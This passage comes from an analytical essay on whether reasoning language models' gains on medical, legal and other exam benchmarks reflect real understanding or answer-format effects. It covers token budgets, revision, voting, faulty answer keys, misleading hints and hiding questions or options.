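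The results differ for the stronger models. Bazoge ran four of them through their developers' own services with default settings: GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o3, and DeepSeek-V3 and its reasoning counterpart R1.

| | GPT-4o | o3 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One correct option: score | 61.0 | 73.2 | 63.3 | 67.0 |
| Shortfall on reasoning questions | 10.4 | 4.1 | 7.5 | 5.3 |
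| Several correct options: score | 43.7 | 55.1 | 46.1 | 48.9 |
| Shortfall on reasoning questions | 9.1 | 5.8 | 9.8 | 7.2 |
| Open questions: score | 68.8 | 82.2 | 52.2 | 74.3 |
| Shortfall on reasoning questions | 13.7 | 8.3 | 13.0 | 9.5 |

In both pairs, the reasoning model also has a clearly smaller shortfall on the open questions. On average, the shortfall shrinks by 4.3 points on questions with one correct option and by 4.4 points on open questions, so the apparent difference between formats disappears for these models.

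The pattern also appears in a third pair that Bazoge examined, Llama-3.3-70B and a version of Llama that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. When questions had one correct option, the original Llama did 8.3 points worse on reasoning questions than on other questions, while the retrained version did 3.2 points better. On open questions, the retrained version had the larger shortfall, 11.9 points against 9.6. The retrained model had the 8,192-token budget, so it's hard to know how much of this odd pattern comes from unfinished answers.

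#### How far the formats are comparable

The three formats use different questions, so these figures can't be used to calculate an exploitation score. The units also differ. In the single-answer format, one point is 1% of the questions. In the open format, another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, marked each answer from 1 to 10, and Bazoge rescaled the average to 100. Answers can get partial marks, and one that only repeats the opening of the question gets about 10 out of 100. An eight-mark shortfall on the open questions may therefore be larger or smaller than an eight-point shortfall on multiple choice.

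In the open format, reference answers average 40 words for reasoning questions and 25 for factual ones. A longer reference gives a grader more points to check, so a model could lose marks on reasoning questions for an incomplete answer even if its central conclusion is right. This would affect every model, with or without reasoning, and may be part of why the shortfall is larger in the open format for all four models in the table.

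Bazoge also removed every multiple-choice test question that any of three small non-reasoning models answered correctly. This made the remaining questions harder, and the open questions were not filtered this way. This explains why o3 scores higher without answer options than with them. The filter may also favour reasoning models in the multiple-choice formats, because it kept only questions that the non-reasoning models got wrong.

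#### The advantage without guessing

Despite these problems, the open questions are decent evidence that the advantage of reasoning models doesn't depend entirely on having answer options. The reasoning model o3 leads GPT-4o by 12 points on questions with one correct option and by 13 marks on open questions. If o3 were better only at choosing between options, its lead on open questions should be close to zero.

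Results on questions with several correct options support the same conclusion. The model isn't told how many options are correct, and the strictest scoring rule requires it to select exactly the right set, so it has to judge every option instead of stopping at the most plausible one. Random guessing succeeds only about 4% of the time. Under this rule, o3 still leads GPT-4o by 11 points.

The size of that lead depends on the scoring. A more lenient measure, the Hamming score, divides the number of correctly chosen options by the number of options that are either chosen or correct. If A, B and C are right and the model picks A, B and D, it scores two out of four, or 0.5, instead of the zero it would get under the strict rule. Under the Hamming score, o3's lead falls from 11 points to less than six, and R1's lead over V3 falls from almost three points to about one. GPT-4o's wrong answers were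 evidently often nearly right. Such answers may deserve credit in an exam, but if the options are drugs to stop before an operation, one wrong choice could cause harm.

The DeepSeek results in the open format are harder to believe. R1 leads V3 by 22 marks there, but by less than four points in multiple choice. V3 slightly beats GPT-4o in both multiple-choice formats, but trails it by 17 marks in the open one. Yet V3 scores close to both other models on measures that compare wording with the reference answer. This may be because the grading program couldn't read many of V3's answers and gave them zero. If so, some of R1's lead comes from how its answers were presented.

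Reasoning could also harm how answers were presented. The smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs often turned an open question into a multiple-choice one in their chain of thought. They made up candidate answers, labelled them with letters, and then replied with only a letter, which the grader could not interpret. Bazoge thinks this may partly explain why these models did no better than ordinary ones. It also suggests that models, at least small ones, can keep choosing between options when the question offers none.

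The single-answer prompt, printed in the paper's preprint, *MediQAl* (Bazoge, 2025), told every model to think step by step before answering, so GPT-4o and V3 could also write out some reasoning. The models trained to reason at length therefore had their 12-point and four-point leads over models that were only asked to reason. Those leads might have been larger if GPT-4o and V3 had answered immediately.

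### The last few points on MedQA

Top models have little left to gain on MedQA, the best-known medical exam set. As of 16 April 2026, the top three models in Vals AI's *MedQA* (2026) were o1 (96.52%), GPT-5.1 (96.38%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (96.37%). Vals AI, a testing company, no longer runs the test on new models because the scores have levelled off.

The order of the top three models means almost nothing, because the 0.15 points between first and third place correspond to about three of the 2,000 questions Vals AI drew from MedQA. The margin of error on each score is about 0.8 points. O1 dates from 2024, and no newer model had overtaken it in more than a year. The newer models probably improved in ways that MedQA can't measure.

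Some of the remaining errors come from faulty test questions. Liu, Liu and Wright, in *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering*, ran an early version of o1 on the 1,273 questions of the MedQA test set. It missed 63, for an accuracy of 95%. The researchers then looked up each missed question in the commercial question bank it had come from. Fourteen needed a figure that MedQA doesn't include. Another 12 contained an ambiguity that the question bank had since corrected but MedQA had not. Faulty questions therefore accounted for 26 of the 63 errors, or 41%.

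One of the ambiguous questions describes a three-month-old girl with a heart murmur and trouble feeding, and asks for the underlying abnormality. The expected answer is a missing piece of chromosome 22, but drinking alcohol during pregnancy could also explain these findings. The corrected version adds that the baby's muscles cramp when someone takes her blood pressure, a sign of low calcium that points to the missing piece. Without that detail, choosing the alcohol option is at most a small mistake.

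Removing the 26 faulty questions raises o1's accuracy from 95% to 97%. This correction is rough because Liu and colleagues checked only the questions that o1 got wrong. The model may have matched the answer key on other faulty questions by luck or because it had seen them in training. A score of 99% on the uncorrected set would be suspicious, because a model would have to match the key on questions that can't be answered properly.

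A careful doctor would have said that a figure was missing. The OpenAI reasoning models o1 and o3-mini didn't do so for any of the 26 questions. GPT-5.2 Pro, a later model, noticed five missing figures and one ambiguity. The accuracy score doesn't measure this failure of reliability.

Liu and colleagues excluded the faulty questions and studied o1's 37 remaining errors. In 11 of them, o1 gave too much weight to some details and too little to others. With a 76-year-old man, for example, it focused on his asbestos exposure and neglected his weight loss, anaemia and decades of heavy smoking, which pointed to lung cancer. Another 11 were mistakes in choosing or understanding treatments. These are failures of medical judgement, and o1 made them despite a long chain of thought.

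The researchers also gave the 37 questions to three other models. O3-mini got 49% right, DeepSeek-R1 got 38%, and GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model, got 41% when prompted to reason step by step. These scores are not a fair comparison of exam performance, because the questions were chosen for o1's failure on them and each score has a margin of error of about 16 points with so few questions. The results show only that different models fail on different questions, even when their overall scores are similar.

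Faulty questions are probably a bigger problem in MediQAl. A medical expert reviewed 150 of its test questions for Bazoge and found nine with wrong answers, seven with outdated answers and four that lacked necessary information, which together make up 13% of the sample. The difficulty filter may have made this worse, because when the answer key is wrong, a small model that answers correctly is marked wrong and the question is kept as difficult. The same problem can affect any exam set built from questions that earlier models failed.

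High exam scores also don't carry over well to hospital work. Ren and colleagues built MR-Bench, a test based on hospital data, and found a large gap between models' exam performance and their accuracy on real clinical decisions. One reason they give is that exam questions often leave out context a clinician would need.

### Written papers in law and finance

The comparisons so far are all medical. Law and finance have exams that could better separate reasoning gains from answer-format effects, because candidates answer both multiple-choice and written questions in the same exam. Most US bar exams, which lawyers must pass to practise, combine multiple choice with essays and practical writing tasks. The last of the three Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) exams, for investment professionals, combines three-option questions with short written answers about a client or portfolio.

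It is useful to compare a reasoning model's lead on the written and multiple-choice parts, after allowing for guessing. CFA multiple-choice questions have three options. If a model learned to answer 15 more questions in every 100 without guessing, it would gain 15 points on a written part with one mark per question, but only ten on multiple choice, because it would already have guessed about five of them correctly. If a study found a 15-point gain on both parts, better knowledge would therefore explain only about two-thirds of the multiple-choice gain.

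The essay and multiple-choice parts are also marked differently. A law student who reaches the wrong conclusion can still earn most of the marks in an essay by identifying the legal issues and applying the right rules, but earns none in multiple choice. Reasoning models might gain more in essays than in multiple choice because they plan better, or because graders like long and well-organised answers. To tell these explanations apart, a study needs to publish the total mark and the marks for individual elements, such as finding the issue, stating the rule and applying it.

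The gain that Ovcharov measured on the Ukrainian exam for judges doesn't show how much reasoning would help with a judge's actual work, because the exam gave the model answers to choose from. A judge has to find the relevant rule and write a decision that would survive an appeal, and the gain on that task could be much larger or much smaller.

The medical pattern may not hold in law and finance. Laws differ between countries and even neighbouring states, so the kind of error that all four models made on the Japanese guidelines could be much more common in law. A model may reason correctly from a rule that doesn't apply where the client lives. Many finance questions require calculations, where reasoning step by step has an obvious advantage over answering immediately, but the answer options can also help a model catch a mistake. Financial advice depends more on weighing a client's goals and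 constraints, and the options may help there by showing which considerations the examiner had in mind.

### Two models differ in more than reasoning

The score gap between a reasoning model and a non-reasoning model doesn't show how much reasoning contributed, because the two usually also differ in size, training data and release date. Kitano and colleagues acknowledge this and say they use "reasoning model" only as a label. Their version of GPT-4o dates from November 2024 and their GPT-5 from August 2025, so OpenAI also had nine months to improve other parts of its models.

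A reasoning model's lead can depend greatly on which non-reasoning model it is compared with. Kitano and colleagues cite an earlier study of nephrology certification-renewal questions in which OpenAI's o1 pro scored 81.3% and GPT-4 scored 51.2%. That lead is 30 points, while GPT-5 led GPT-4o by 18. Since o1 pro was the weaker of the two reasoning models, its lead was larger because GPT-4 was weaker than GPT-4o, if the two sets of questions were about equally hard.

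Other improvements to models can raise scores as much as reasoning does. On Vals AI's list, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 93.16% on MedQA with its thinking mode off, while DeepSeek-R1, an older reasoning model, scores 90.80%. On the same list, o3 scores almost eight points higher than GPT-4o, but Opus 4.5 gains less than three points when its thinking mode is on.

R1 and V3 are the most closely matched pair here, because DeepSeek trained both from the same base model. On the single-answer French questions, where both had instructions to think step by step, R1 led V3 by less than four points. OpenAI's o3 led GPT-4o by more than three times as much. OpenAI's training for reasoning may have been better, or much of o3's lead may have come from changes unrelated to reasoning.

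Even this pair gives inconsistent results. On Vals AI's list, R1 leads V3 by ten points on MedQA. The questions there are different and in another language, and V3 scored 81%, which left more room for improvement than a model like GPT-4o had. DeepSeek also gave R1 further training that V3 didn't get, so some of R1's lead could come from what it learned rather than the length of its answers. Kitano and colleagues recommend comparing different reasoning settings of a single model, which keeps its knowledge and training the same.

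## Experiments that change only the amount of reasoning

Researchers can change how much a model reasons without changing the model. They can prompt the model to reason in steps, raise or lower the token budget, or use the developer's effort setting. A difference in score can still come from the answer format, because a model with less room to reason may run out of tokens before it answers, or hedge between several answer letters.

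### Telling a model to think step by step

The easiest experiment is to add a sentence to the prompt that asks the model to reason. According to *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025), this had worked best in mathematics, coding and other tasks that depend on strict logic. Two studies from 2024 found no consistent benefit for general models on medical questions.

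*m1* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports averages over ten medical test sets for the Qwen2.5 models, which Alibaba released in 2024 and did not train to reason at length. The last column gives results for the same model after the researchers trained it on 1,000 medical questions with chains of thought generated by DeepSeek-R1.

| | Ordinary prompt | Told to write steps | Trained on 1,000 reasoning examples |
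|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters: average | 51.3% | 53.4% | 57.8% |
| MedQA | 61.5% | 64.5% | 71.0% |
| MedXpertQA | 12.2% | 13.2% | 16.3% |
| 32 billion parameters: average | 60.7% | 61.0% | 68.2% |
| MedQA | 75.3% | 74.9% | 83.5% |
| MedXpertQA | 13.9% | 14.6% | 25.5% |

The instruction added about two points to the small model's average and almost nothing to the larger one's. On MedMCQA, where few questions need more than recall, it lowered both models' scores by about half a point. This may be partly because these models often write out some steps without being told to.

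Training on the 1,000 examples helped much more, but the last column doesn't measure the effect of longer reasoning alone. The examples came from exam collections, mostly MedMCQA and MedQA, so the model could have learned medical facts and the style of the exams along with the habit of reasoning.

Wu and colleagues ran the prompt experiment on a much larger scale, with 95 models and 87 tasks in nine languages. The tasks used hospital records, case reports and online consultations instead of exam questions. Some required a diagnosis, and others required extracting every drug or event from a note. The researchers compared prompting for only the final answer with prompting for step-by-step reasoning first. With the reasoning prompt, 82 of the 95 models scored lower. GPT-4o lost 3.5 points, DeepSeek-R1 lost 2.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 1.6. Of the 13 models that improved, ten gained less than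 a point.

This is strong evidence that asking for steps isn't a safe default when a model has to read a messy note accurately, but weaker evidence that reasoning itself does harm. R1 reasons before every answer, whatever the prompt says, so its loss of 2.1 points came from asking it to also write out steps.

The scoring may also have penalised the longer outputs. For the extraction tasks, the model had to reproduce each item with all its attributes, and for question answering and summaries, the software counted overlapping words. A model that reasons first and then phrases its answer more loosely will lose points on both kinds of task. In one further analysis, Wu and colleagues included only models that gave a valid response more than 90% of the time when reasoning, which implies that others did not. However, they repeated the comparison on four models with four rewordings of each prompt,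 and the scores fell each time, so unlucky prompt wording doesn't explain the result.

### More room for models that use it

The broadest budget experiment is *Model and Task-Aware Test-Time Scaling Strategies*, a 2026 study from Yonsei University. The researchers tested openly available models from 2024 and 2025, with about 3 to 120 billion parameters, on five text question sets. They rated PubMedQA as easy, MedQA and MedBullets (another 308 questions in the style of the US licensing exam) as intermediate, and MedXpertQA and MedCalc-Bench as difficult.

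Each run had a maximum output length, which ranged up to 8,192 tokens. A model could finish early, but if it reached the limit without answering, the software added the opening of the answer box to its unfinished text, and the model had to fill in an answer immediately. This avoids the unreadable outputs that complicate many other comparisons. Models without reasoning training were also told to think step by step.

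Those models typically stopped after 500 to 1,000 tokens even when they were allowed more, so their accuracy levelled off at about that point.

Reasoning models, by contrast, wrote more as the limit rose and got more answers right on MedXpertQA and MedCalc-Bench, though most gained little or nothing on PubMedQA. OpenAI's gpt-oss models kept their reasoning short on the easy sets even when the limit was high, and reasoned at much greater length on the hard ones. The main change since the early prompting studies is that longer reasoning now improves scores on medical questions too, at least on difficult ones and in models trained to use it.

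This pattern fits Thapa and colleagues' finding that very few PubMedQA questions need complex reasoning, while most MedXpertQA questions do. But scores on MedXpertQA also start very low, which leaves more room for improvement. MedCalc-Bench largely tests formulas and arithmetic, so a gain there extends the old result about mathematics more than it shows better clinical judgement. Models with extra medical training did worse on MedCalc-Bench than general models, although they too improved with a larger reasoning budget.

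The term "reasoning model" covers models that respond differently to a larger reasoning budget. HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical model trained on reasoning written by GPT-4o, produced short chains and gained little from a larger budget, while the m1 models, trained on DeepSeek-R1's longer chains, gained a lot. The Yonsei researchers suggest that the models copied the length of the reasoning they were trained on, which seems likely.

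Huang and colleagues found that m1's accuracy rose with the reasoning budget up to about 4,000 tokens, then levelled off or fell. They attribute this to overthinking, but m1's training data may also explain it. Most of the training examples were around 1,000 tokens long and very few exceeded 3,000, so the model may handle longer chains badly because it has rarely seen them. I would not treat 4,000 tokens as a general limit on useful medical reasoning.

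Extra reasoning helped less on questions with images, where it can't do much if the model has misread the image. On a set of simple image questions, most models in the Yonsei study didn't improve at all. On the image half of MedXpertQA, some large models improved, but less than they did on text questions.

### When the budget runs out mid-thought

Experiments that cap a model's reasoning tokens have a built-in format effect. A reasoning model limited to 512 tokens starts its usual long argument instead of a shorter one that would fit, and the software cuts it off and forces an answer. The score at that budget therefore partly measures how well the model guesses when interrupted.

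Suppose a model gets 80% of questions right when it finishes reasoning and 50% when it has to answer early. If it finishes 30% of the questions under a small budget, it scores $0.3 \times 80 + 0.7 \times 50 = 59\%$. If it finishes 95% under a large one, it scores 78.5%. Accuracy has risen by almost 20 points, although its finished reasoning is no better than before. (In practice, the questions it finishes early are probably also the easier ones.) The gain is real for anyone who would otherwise have cut the model off, but it is much less informative for a user choosing between a model that reasons at length and one designed to answer briefly.

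Bi, Chen and colleagues (2025) allow a closer look at this in *Exploring Efficiency Frontiers of Thinking Budget in Medical Reasoning* by printing some of the answers models gave at each budget. They tested Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 235 billion parameters and smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1 on 15 sets of 200 multiple-choice questions, with reasoning budgets of 0, 64, 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 tokens and with no limit. Qwen3 has its own budget control. For R1, they generated a full chain of thought and cut it to the required length.

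Small models gained 15 to 20 points from reasoning, and large ones gained 5 to 10. Most of the gain came within the first 256 tokens, and little came after 512. The largest Qwen3 model usually wrote 1,000 to 2,000 tokens when allowed to continue. Either the first few hundred tokens contain most of the useful reasoning, or they do something simpler, such as getting the model to choose one answer.

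The printed cases suggest that the second explanation accounts for at least part of the gain. One question describes a 68-year-old man with brief attacks of shaking and weakness in his right arm and leg, and asks for his score on a scale of stroke risk. The correct answer, out of six options, is C, four points. With no reasoning, three of the Qwen3 models answered "B, C, D, E, F", and the smallest named all six letters. At 512 tokens, all of them answered C. Some of that improvement certainly comes from better arithmetic, since the largest model first chose six points and corrected itself once it had enough tokens to add up the parts. But a model that names five of the six letters has not followed the format of a single-answer exam, and it gets no credit even if it favors the right answer.

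Another case shows that cutting reasoning short can make an answer worse. A woman has had nerve damage for eight months but learned only two months ago that her blood sugar was high, so diabetes is an unlikely cause. The largest Qwen3 model gave the correct cause, an abnormal blood protein, with no reasoning and with 64 or 128 reasoning tokens. It listed four causes at 256 tokens and three at 512, then gave only the correct one again at 1,024. The model seems to have been working through alternatives when the budget ran out, and it reported them all.

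Three selected cases can't show how often this happened across 3,000 questions, but they are enough reason that plots of accuracy against budget should also include the share of answers that name exactly one option. Bi and colleagues fit their curves with a formula in which accuracy rises as 0.08 times the natural logarithm of the budget. The formula can't be right as printed, because it implies that the first 255 tokens raise accuracy by 44 points, more than twice the largest gain they report.

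### Revising one answer or voting on many

The Yonsei researchers also compared two other ways to spend tokens, using 7-billion-parameter versions of HuatuoGPT-o1 and m1.

For revision, the model first writes up to 512 tokens. The software then adds the word "wait", and the model reconsiders or extends its earlier text for another round. The answer after the last round counts.

For voting, the model answers the same question several times independently, with some randomness so that the attempts differ. The length-weighted vote described earlier (votes divided by the logarithm of average length) then determines the final answer. If nine of 16 attempts answer C and average 400 tokens, and seven answer B and average 200, C wins by 1.50 to 1.32. With eight votes each at the same average lengths, B would win by 1.51 to 1.34. In a vote of this size, length mostly affects the result when the counts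 are nearly tied.

On PubMedQA, more rounds of revision lowered the accuracy of both models, and voting did better than raising the budget. On MedQA and MedBullets, HuatuoGPT-o1 gained little from revision or a larger budget and more from voting, while m1 did best with its tokens split evenly between revision and voting. On MedXpertQA, m1 did best with revision alone. On MedCalc-Bench, both models improved with revision, but a single long chain of reasoning did even better. That makes sense for a calculation, because an interruption can cause errors in carrying numbers from one step to the next.

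Revision can lower scores on easy questions and raise them on hard ones even if its error rates are the same on both. If each round overturns 5% of the right answers and corrects 10% of the wrong ones, a model that starts at 80% loses four points and gains two, while a model that starts at 20% loses one point and gains eight. At these rates, scores move toward two-thirds, so the same revision process would look harmful on PubMedQA and helpful on MedXpertQA. This is a problem for hospitals, because revision would lower accuracy on routine questions, which the model mostly gets right already.

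The researchers also recorded coverage, the share of questions for which the right answer appeared in at least one round or attempt. On PubMedQA, m1's coverage rose with more revision while its accuracy fell. They take this to mean that the model found the right answer and then abandoned it. That clearly happens, but rising coverage is weak evidence of ability when there are only a few options. Four random guesses among yes, no and maybe would include the right answer on 80% of questions. With MedXpertQA's ten options, 16 random guesses would include it on 81%. Coverage is more informative on MedCalc-Bench, which has no options to guess from.

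Huang and colleagues had earlier tried the "Wait" method on m1 and found that it hardly helped. The two results conflict less than they seem to. Huang and colleagues added the word when the model would otherwise have stopped, and capped the total at 2,048 tokens. In the Yonsei study, the first round ended after 512 tokens, when m1 was probably still working on many of the harder questions. *Rethinking Test-Time Scaling for Medical AI* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of that study, describes up to 16 such rounds. Some of the apparent success of revision on MedXpertQA may just be the model finishing its first attempt.

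Voting adds little delay because independent attempts can run at the same time, whereas each round of revision has to wait for the one before.

### Long chains and missing facts

Models tend to write more on questions they get wrong, a pattern Warner and colleagues saw across the models in Medmarks. Hard questions produce both long reasoning and wrong answers, so the pattern doesn't show that the extra reasoning caused the errors.

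Wu and colleagues tried to separate the effect of reasoning length from that of question difficulty. They sorted each model's answers into ten groups by reasoning length, then compared each group with the same model's direct answers to the same questions. The loss from reasoning grew with length, from roughly 5% to 15% for GPT-4o and up to 22% for a medical version of Llama. The direct answers got worse much more slowly across the groups, so difficulty doesn't fully explain the growing loss.

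This still doesn't prove that length causes the harm, because the researchers grouped the items by the length of the same chains they were evaluating. If a model misreads a note and keeps repeating the same steps, the item ends up in the longest group because the reasoning has already gone wrong. A fair test has to set the length independently of how the reasoning goes, as the budget and revision experiments do. Those experiments found harm mainly on easy questions and after forced revision.

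Wu and colleagues also found that reasoning did less damage when it mentioned more of the medical concepts in the patient's note and fewer that weren't there. Long reasoning that keeps to the note is probably safer than short reasoning that brings in concepts from outside it.

The failures Huang and colleagues describe have more to do with knowledge. One question depended on the fact that the anterior ethmoidal, a small artery supplying the nose, branches from the internal carotid system. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on 1,000 examples lacked this fact and answered incorrectly, despite writing the longest chain of the three m1 models. The model trained on 23,000 examples and the larger model both had the fact and needed only a short chain. In another case, the model correctly identified the artery that stops a fused kidney from rising to its normal position. When forced to reason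 again, it produced faulty anatomy and changed its answer.

There is good reason to expect long reasoning to help less in medicine than in mathematics. A mistake in algebra can become apparent when the next line doesn't work out, but a factual error about an artery usually doesn't contradict anything else in the chain, so the model can reread its reasoning many times without detecting it. This concern applies less to the largest models, which have more factual knowledge. It probably applies to law as well, where a model can reason from the wrong statute without ever reaching a contradiction.

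### A wrong hint from an expert

One test in the Yonsei study is closer to a measure of reliability than of exam performance. The researchers took questions from MedQA, MedBullets and MedXpertQA and asked GPT-4o to pick the most plausible wrong option for each. They then added to the prompt a comment from "another physician" who favoured that option. The physician was either a novice or an expert, and thought the answer was "probably A" or was "confident" of it.

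HuatuoGPT-o1 and m1 answered these questions in three ways: with the default 512 tokens, with 8,192 tokens, and with the mix of revision and voting that had worked best for each model. The hints generally lowered accuracy, and the models were particularly sensitive to whether the physician was an expert. HuatuoGPT-o1 gained almost nothing from the larger budget and sometimes did worse, but the mix of revision and voting helped it in most cases. The larger budget worked better for m1. Both models could regain about the accuracy they had without a hint on MedQA, but a substantial gap remained on MedXpertQA with every method.

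So more reasoning protects a model from a colleague's misleading hint on questions it can mostly answer anyway, but much less on hard questions, where a doctor is more likely to want help. Part of m1's recovery may come from the interruption effect, because m1 could not finish many of the questions in 512 tokens, with or without a hint.

I think the researchers are only half right to call the response to expert hints a vulnerability. An expert's confident opinion is normally good evidence, and a model that is unsure between two options should move towards the one the expert prefers. Every hint in this test was wrong, so a model that ignored all advice would never have been misled. A better test would include correct hints too, and measure whether longer reasoning helps the model tell them from wrong ones. The hints also gave no reasons, whereas a real colleague would usually mention a finding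 that the model could check against the case.

Both models are small by current standards. In the test by Thapa and colleagues, a wrong suggestion barely affected OpenAI's o4-mini, but the suggestion was not attributed to an expert and came with a warning that it might be wrong. The result therefore doesn't establish that larger models would resist a confident specialist equally well.

### Effort settings on newer models

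Many developers now let users choose an effort level, such as medium or high. This mostly avoids the interruption problem, because the model determines when its reasoning ends.

Warner and colleagues report that scores on Medmarks rose almost steadily as models got more reasoning effort, but the rise can be small. On the 19 tests that software can mark, gpt-oss 120b had a win rate of 0.577 at medium effort and 0.587 at high effort. (A win rate summarises how a model compares with the others in the suite, so it isn't a percentage of correct answers.) The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, had 0.663, and its lead over gpt-oss at high effort was about eight times the difference between the two effort settings.

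Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, a more recent model, scores 58 on Artificial Analysis' *Healthcare & Medical Index* at its "max" setting and 56 at "xhigh", the next one down. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 54 at max. Opus's two-point gain is modest, but both are high-effort settings, and a comparison with low effort could look very different.

The index also makes it hard to tell what improved. Only a quarter of it is medical knowledge, and a tenth is a general reasoning test. Another 40% comes from agent tasks, such as preparing documents or operating software. A five-point rise on those tasks alone would raise the index by two points, even if the model's answers to medical questions got no better. However, a tenth of the score depends on not making up answers to health questions, which exams don't measure.

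Sophont's *Medmarks v0.1, a new LLM benchmark suite of medical tasks*, an earlier release of the same suite, reports that extra reasoning effort improved results on all but two datasets. The exceptions were PubMedQA, as in the Yonsei study, and Med-HALT-NOTA, in which the correct choice is "none of the above". A model that had become better at solving the medical problems should have improved on Med-HALT-NOTA too, unless it used the extra reasoning to find a case for one of the wrong options.

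## Experiments that hide the question or the answer options

A reasoning model can use a long chain of thought to solve the problem or to reason about the answer options. Researchers can tell these apart by hiding the options, so that the model has to produce the answer itself, or by hiding the question, so that it can reason only about the options. Two studies did this with many models and reached very different conclusions. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown concluded that reasoning models are "test exploiters", while Balepur, Desai and Rudinger concluded that much of what models do when given only the options takes real skill.

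### Several ways to pose one question

Here is an invented question. A child weighs 16 kg and needs 15 mg of paracetamol per kilogram, and the syrup contains 24 mg per millilitre. How many millilitres should the child get: 5, 8, 10 or 15? Raman and colleagues posed their questions in four main arrangements:

- The model sees the question and the options, reasons, and picks one. This is the ordinary exam.
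- It sees only the question and has to write "10" itself.
- It sees only "5, 8, 10, 15" and reasons about which is most likely to be right.
- It reasons about the question alone, then sees the options and picks one. (Most reasoning models reasoned again at this point.)

They also ran versions in which the statement "No other option is correct" replaced one of the options. On four-option questions, this statement replaced the right answer a quarter of the time and a random wrong answer otherwise, so a model that always chose it would score no better than chance.

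The 27 models ranged from a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters to OpenAI's o3. The 15 question sets covered school science, common sense, mathematics, programming, economics and general academic knowledge, and only one, MedMCQA, was devoted to medicine. The non-reasoning models also wrote out steps in most arrangements, so the study mainly compares models trained to reason with models instructed to reason step by step.

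### Seeing the options before reasoning

Every model above about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when it was given the answer options before reasoning than when it was given only the question. Guessing explains some of this gap, but nearly every model still did better with the options after the researchers raised its free-text score to account for lucky guesses.

Raman and colleagues report an even larger gap for reasoning models, but this can't be true of o3. It scored 77.34% without answer options, so seeing them could add at most 22.66 points. That score is also good evidence of real ability, since o3 had nothing to choose from.

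The options might just correct small slips. A model that works out 9.6 ml for the child will probably pick 10 ml. For the questions that a model got right only with the options, Raman and colleagues checked how often the right option was the one closest to its wrong free-text answer. This happened about 23% of the time for reasoning models, but much more often for some small ordinary models, including 86% of the time for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. For reasoning models, the other roughly 77% includes lucky guesses, elimination and working backwards, such as multiplying each volume by 24 to see which gives 240 mg.

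The arrangement with the question first can show whether it matters when the reasoning happens. Raman and colleagues calculated

$$E_{\text{QMC}} = (A_{\text{both}} - A_{\text{options}}) - \left(A_{\text{question first}} - \frac{1}{k}\right)$$

where each $A$ is the accuracy in one arrangement and $k$ is the number of options. Subtracting $A_{\text{options}}$ removes what the model could get from the options alone. If a model scores 90% with both, 38% with only the options and 70% with the question first, then $E_{\text{QMC}}$ is $0.52 - 0.45 = 0.07$. Those seven points come from combining the options with the question while reasoning.

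This figure was positive for all but one of the models the researchers could test this way. It was largest for the Qwen3 models, whose reasoning they could switch off for the final choice. The measure is fairly conservative, because they counted a question-first answer as correct if either the free text or the chosen letter was right. The researchers concluded that multiple choice predicts free-text performance well when a model reasons only before it sees the options.

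The size of the gap is less certain because a strict automatic program graded the free-text answers. For numbers, it rounded the reference answer to as many decimals as the model had given and required an exact match. If the reference is 3.846, the program accepts 3.85 but rejects 3.847, which most people would accept. According to the printed code, it also rejects 50/13, which equals 3.846 to three decimals. A model shown the options would choose 3.846 and get the point. A language-model grader would probably have narrowed the gap, since *Eliminating Discriminative Shortcuts in Multiple Choice Evaluations with Answer Matching* reports that such graders agree closely with human markers.

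Wrong answer keys can also widen the gap between multiple-choice and computed-answer accuracy. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) compared models that chose an option with models that wrote a program to compute the answer. An audit flagged 19 of the 67 question templates as defective. Removing the faulty keys raised accuracy by 6 to 18 points for computed answers, but only by 2 to 6 points for multiple choice. A model can sometimes recognise the option the examiner wanted even when no correct calculation leads to it.

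The comparison with and without options used only questions whose reference answer the grading program could process, which favours numbers and formulas. It therefore probably includes very little medicine and many problems of the kind where plugging in the options works best. The 30 to 40 point difference shouldn't be applied to a medical exam.

### "No other option is correct"

With the question hidden, reasoning models scored 12.63 points higher on average than non-reasoning models. This lead fell to 5.29 points when the "no other option" statement replaced one of the options. The obvious interpretation is that reasoning models had been recognising the right answer among the options, and couldn't when it was missing.

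But the reasoning models also chose "none of the above" 55.82% of the time, compared with 30.05% for the other models, although it was correct only 25% of the time. At that rate, a reasoning model must get at least 31% of the questions wrong, however well it understands the remaining options. The minimum for the other models is 5%. The reasoning models chose it more because, as their chains of thought show, they more often treated the task as a trick question and "none of the above" as a common answer to trick questions. Some of their lost lead therefore comes from wrong assumptions about how the test was designed.

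The suspicion mostly disappeared when the question was visible. The 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 correctly avoided the statement on 94% of the questions that had a right option. When the right answer was missing, it chose the statement only 58% of the time and a wrong option the other 42%. These errors are more worrying than a low score with the question hidden, because a doctor who suggests two diagnoses to a model may have missed the right one.

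### Why harder options didn't solve the problem

Exam designers often respond to guessing by adding more wrong options and making them more plausible. Raman and colleagues tested this approach by comparing MMLU, which has four options per question, with MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten. To put both on one scale, they converted options-only accuracy $A$ to $(kA - 1)/(k - 1)$, where $k$ is the number of options. The result is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect score. An accuracy of 30% with four options and 16% with ten both convert to about 0.07.

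On this scale, most models did worse on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU when the question was hidden, but two Mistral models did better. Reasoning models also gained more from MMLU-Pro's options than ordinary models gained from MMLU's. Extra options lower the score from blind guessing, but each one also gives the model another statement to compare with the rest or reject as false. A wrong option that misleads a weak model may help a strong model that can identify the error.

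### The same models with reasoning on and off

Balepur and colleagues tested 12 models on 1,000 questions from each of three sets: ARC (school science), MMLU, and SuperGPQA (graduate subjects). Each model answered with and without reasoning, and with the question shown and hidden. To control reasoning, the researchers switched the developer's reasoning setting between "none" and "medium" where there was one, and changed the prompt for the other models.

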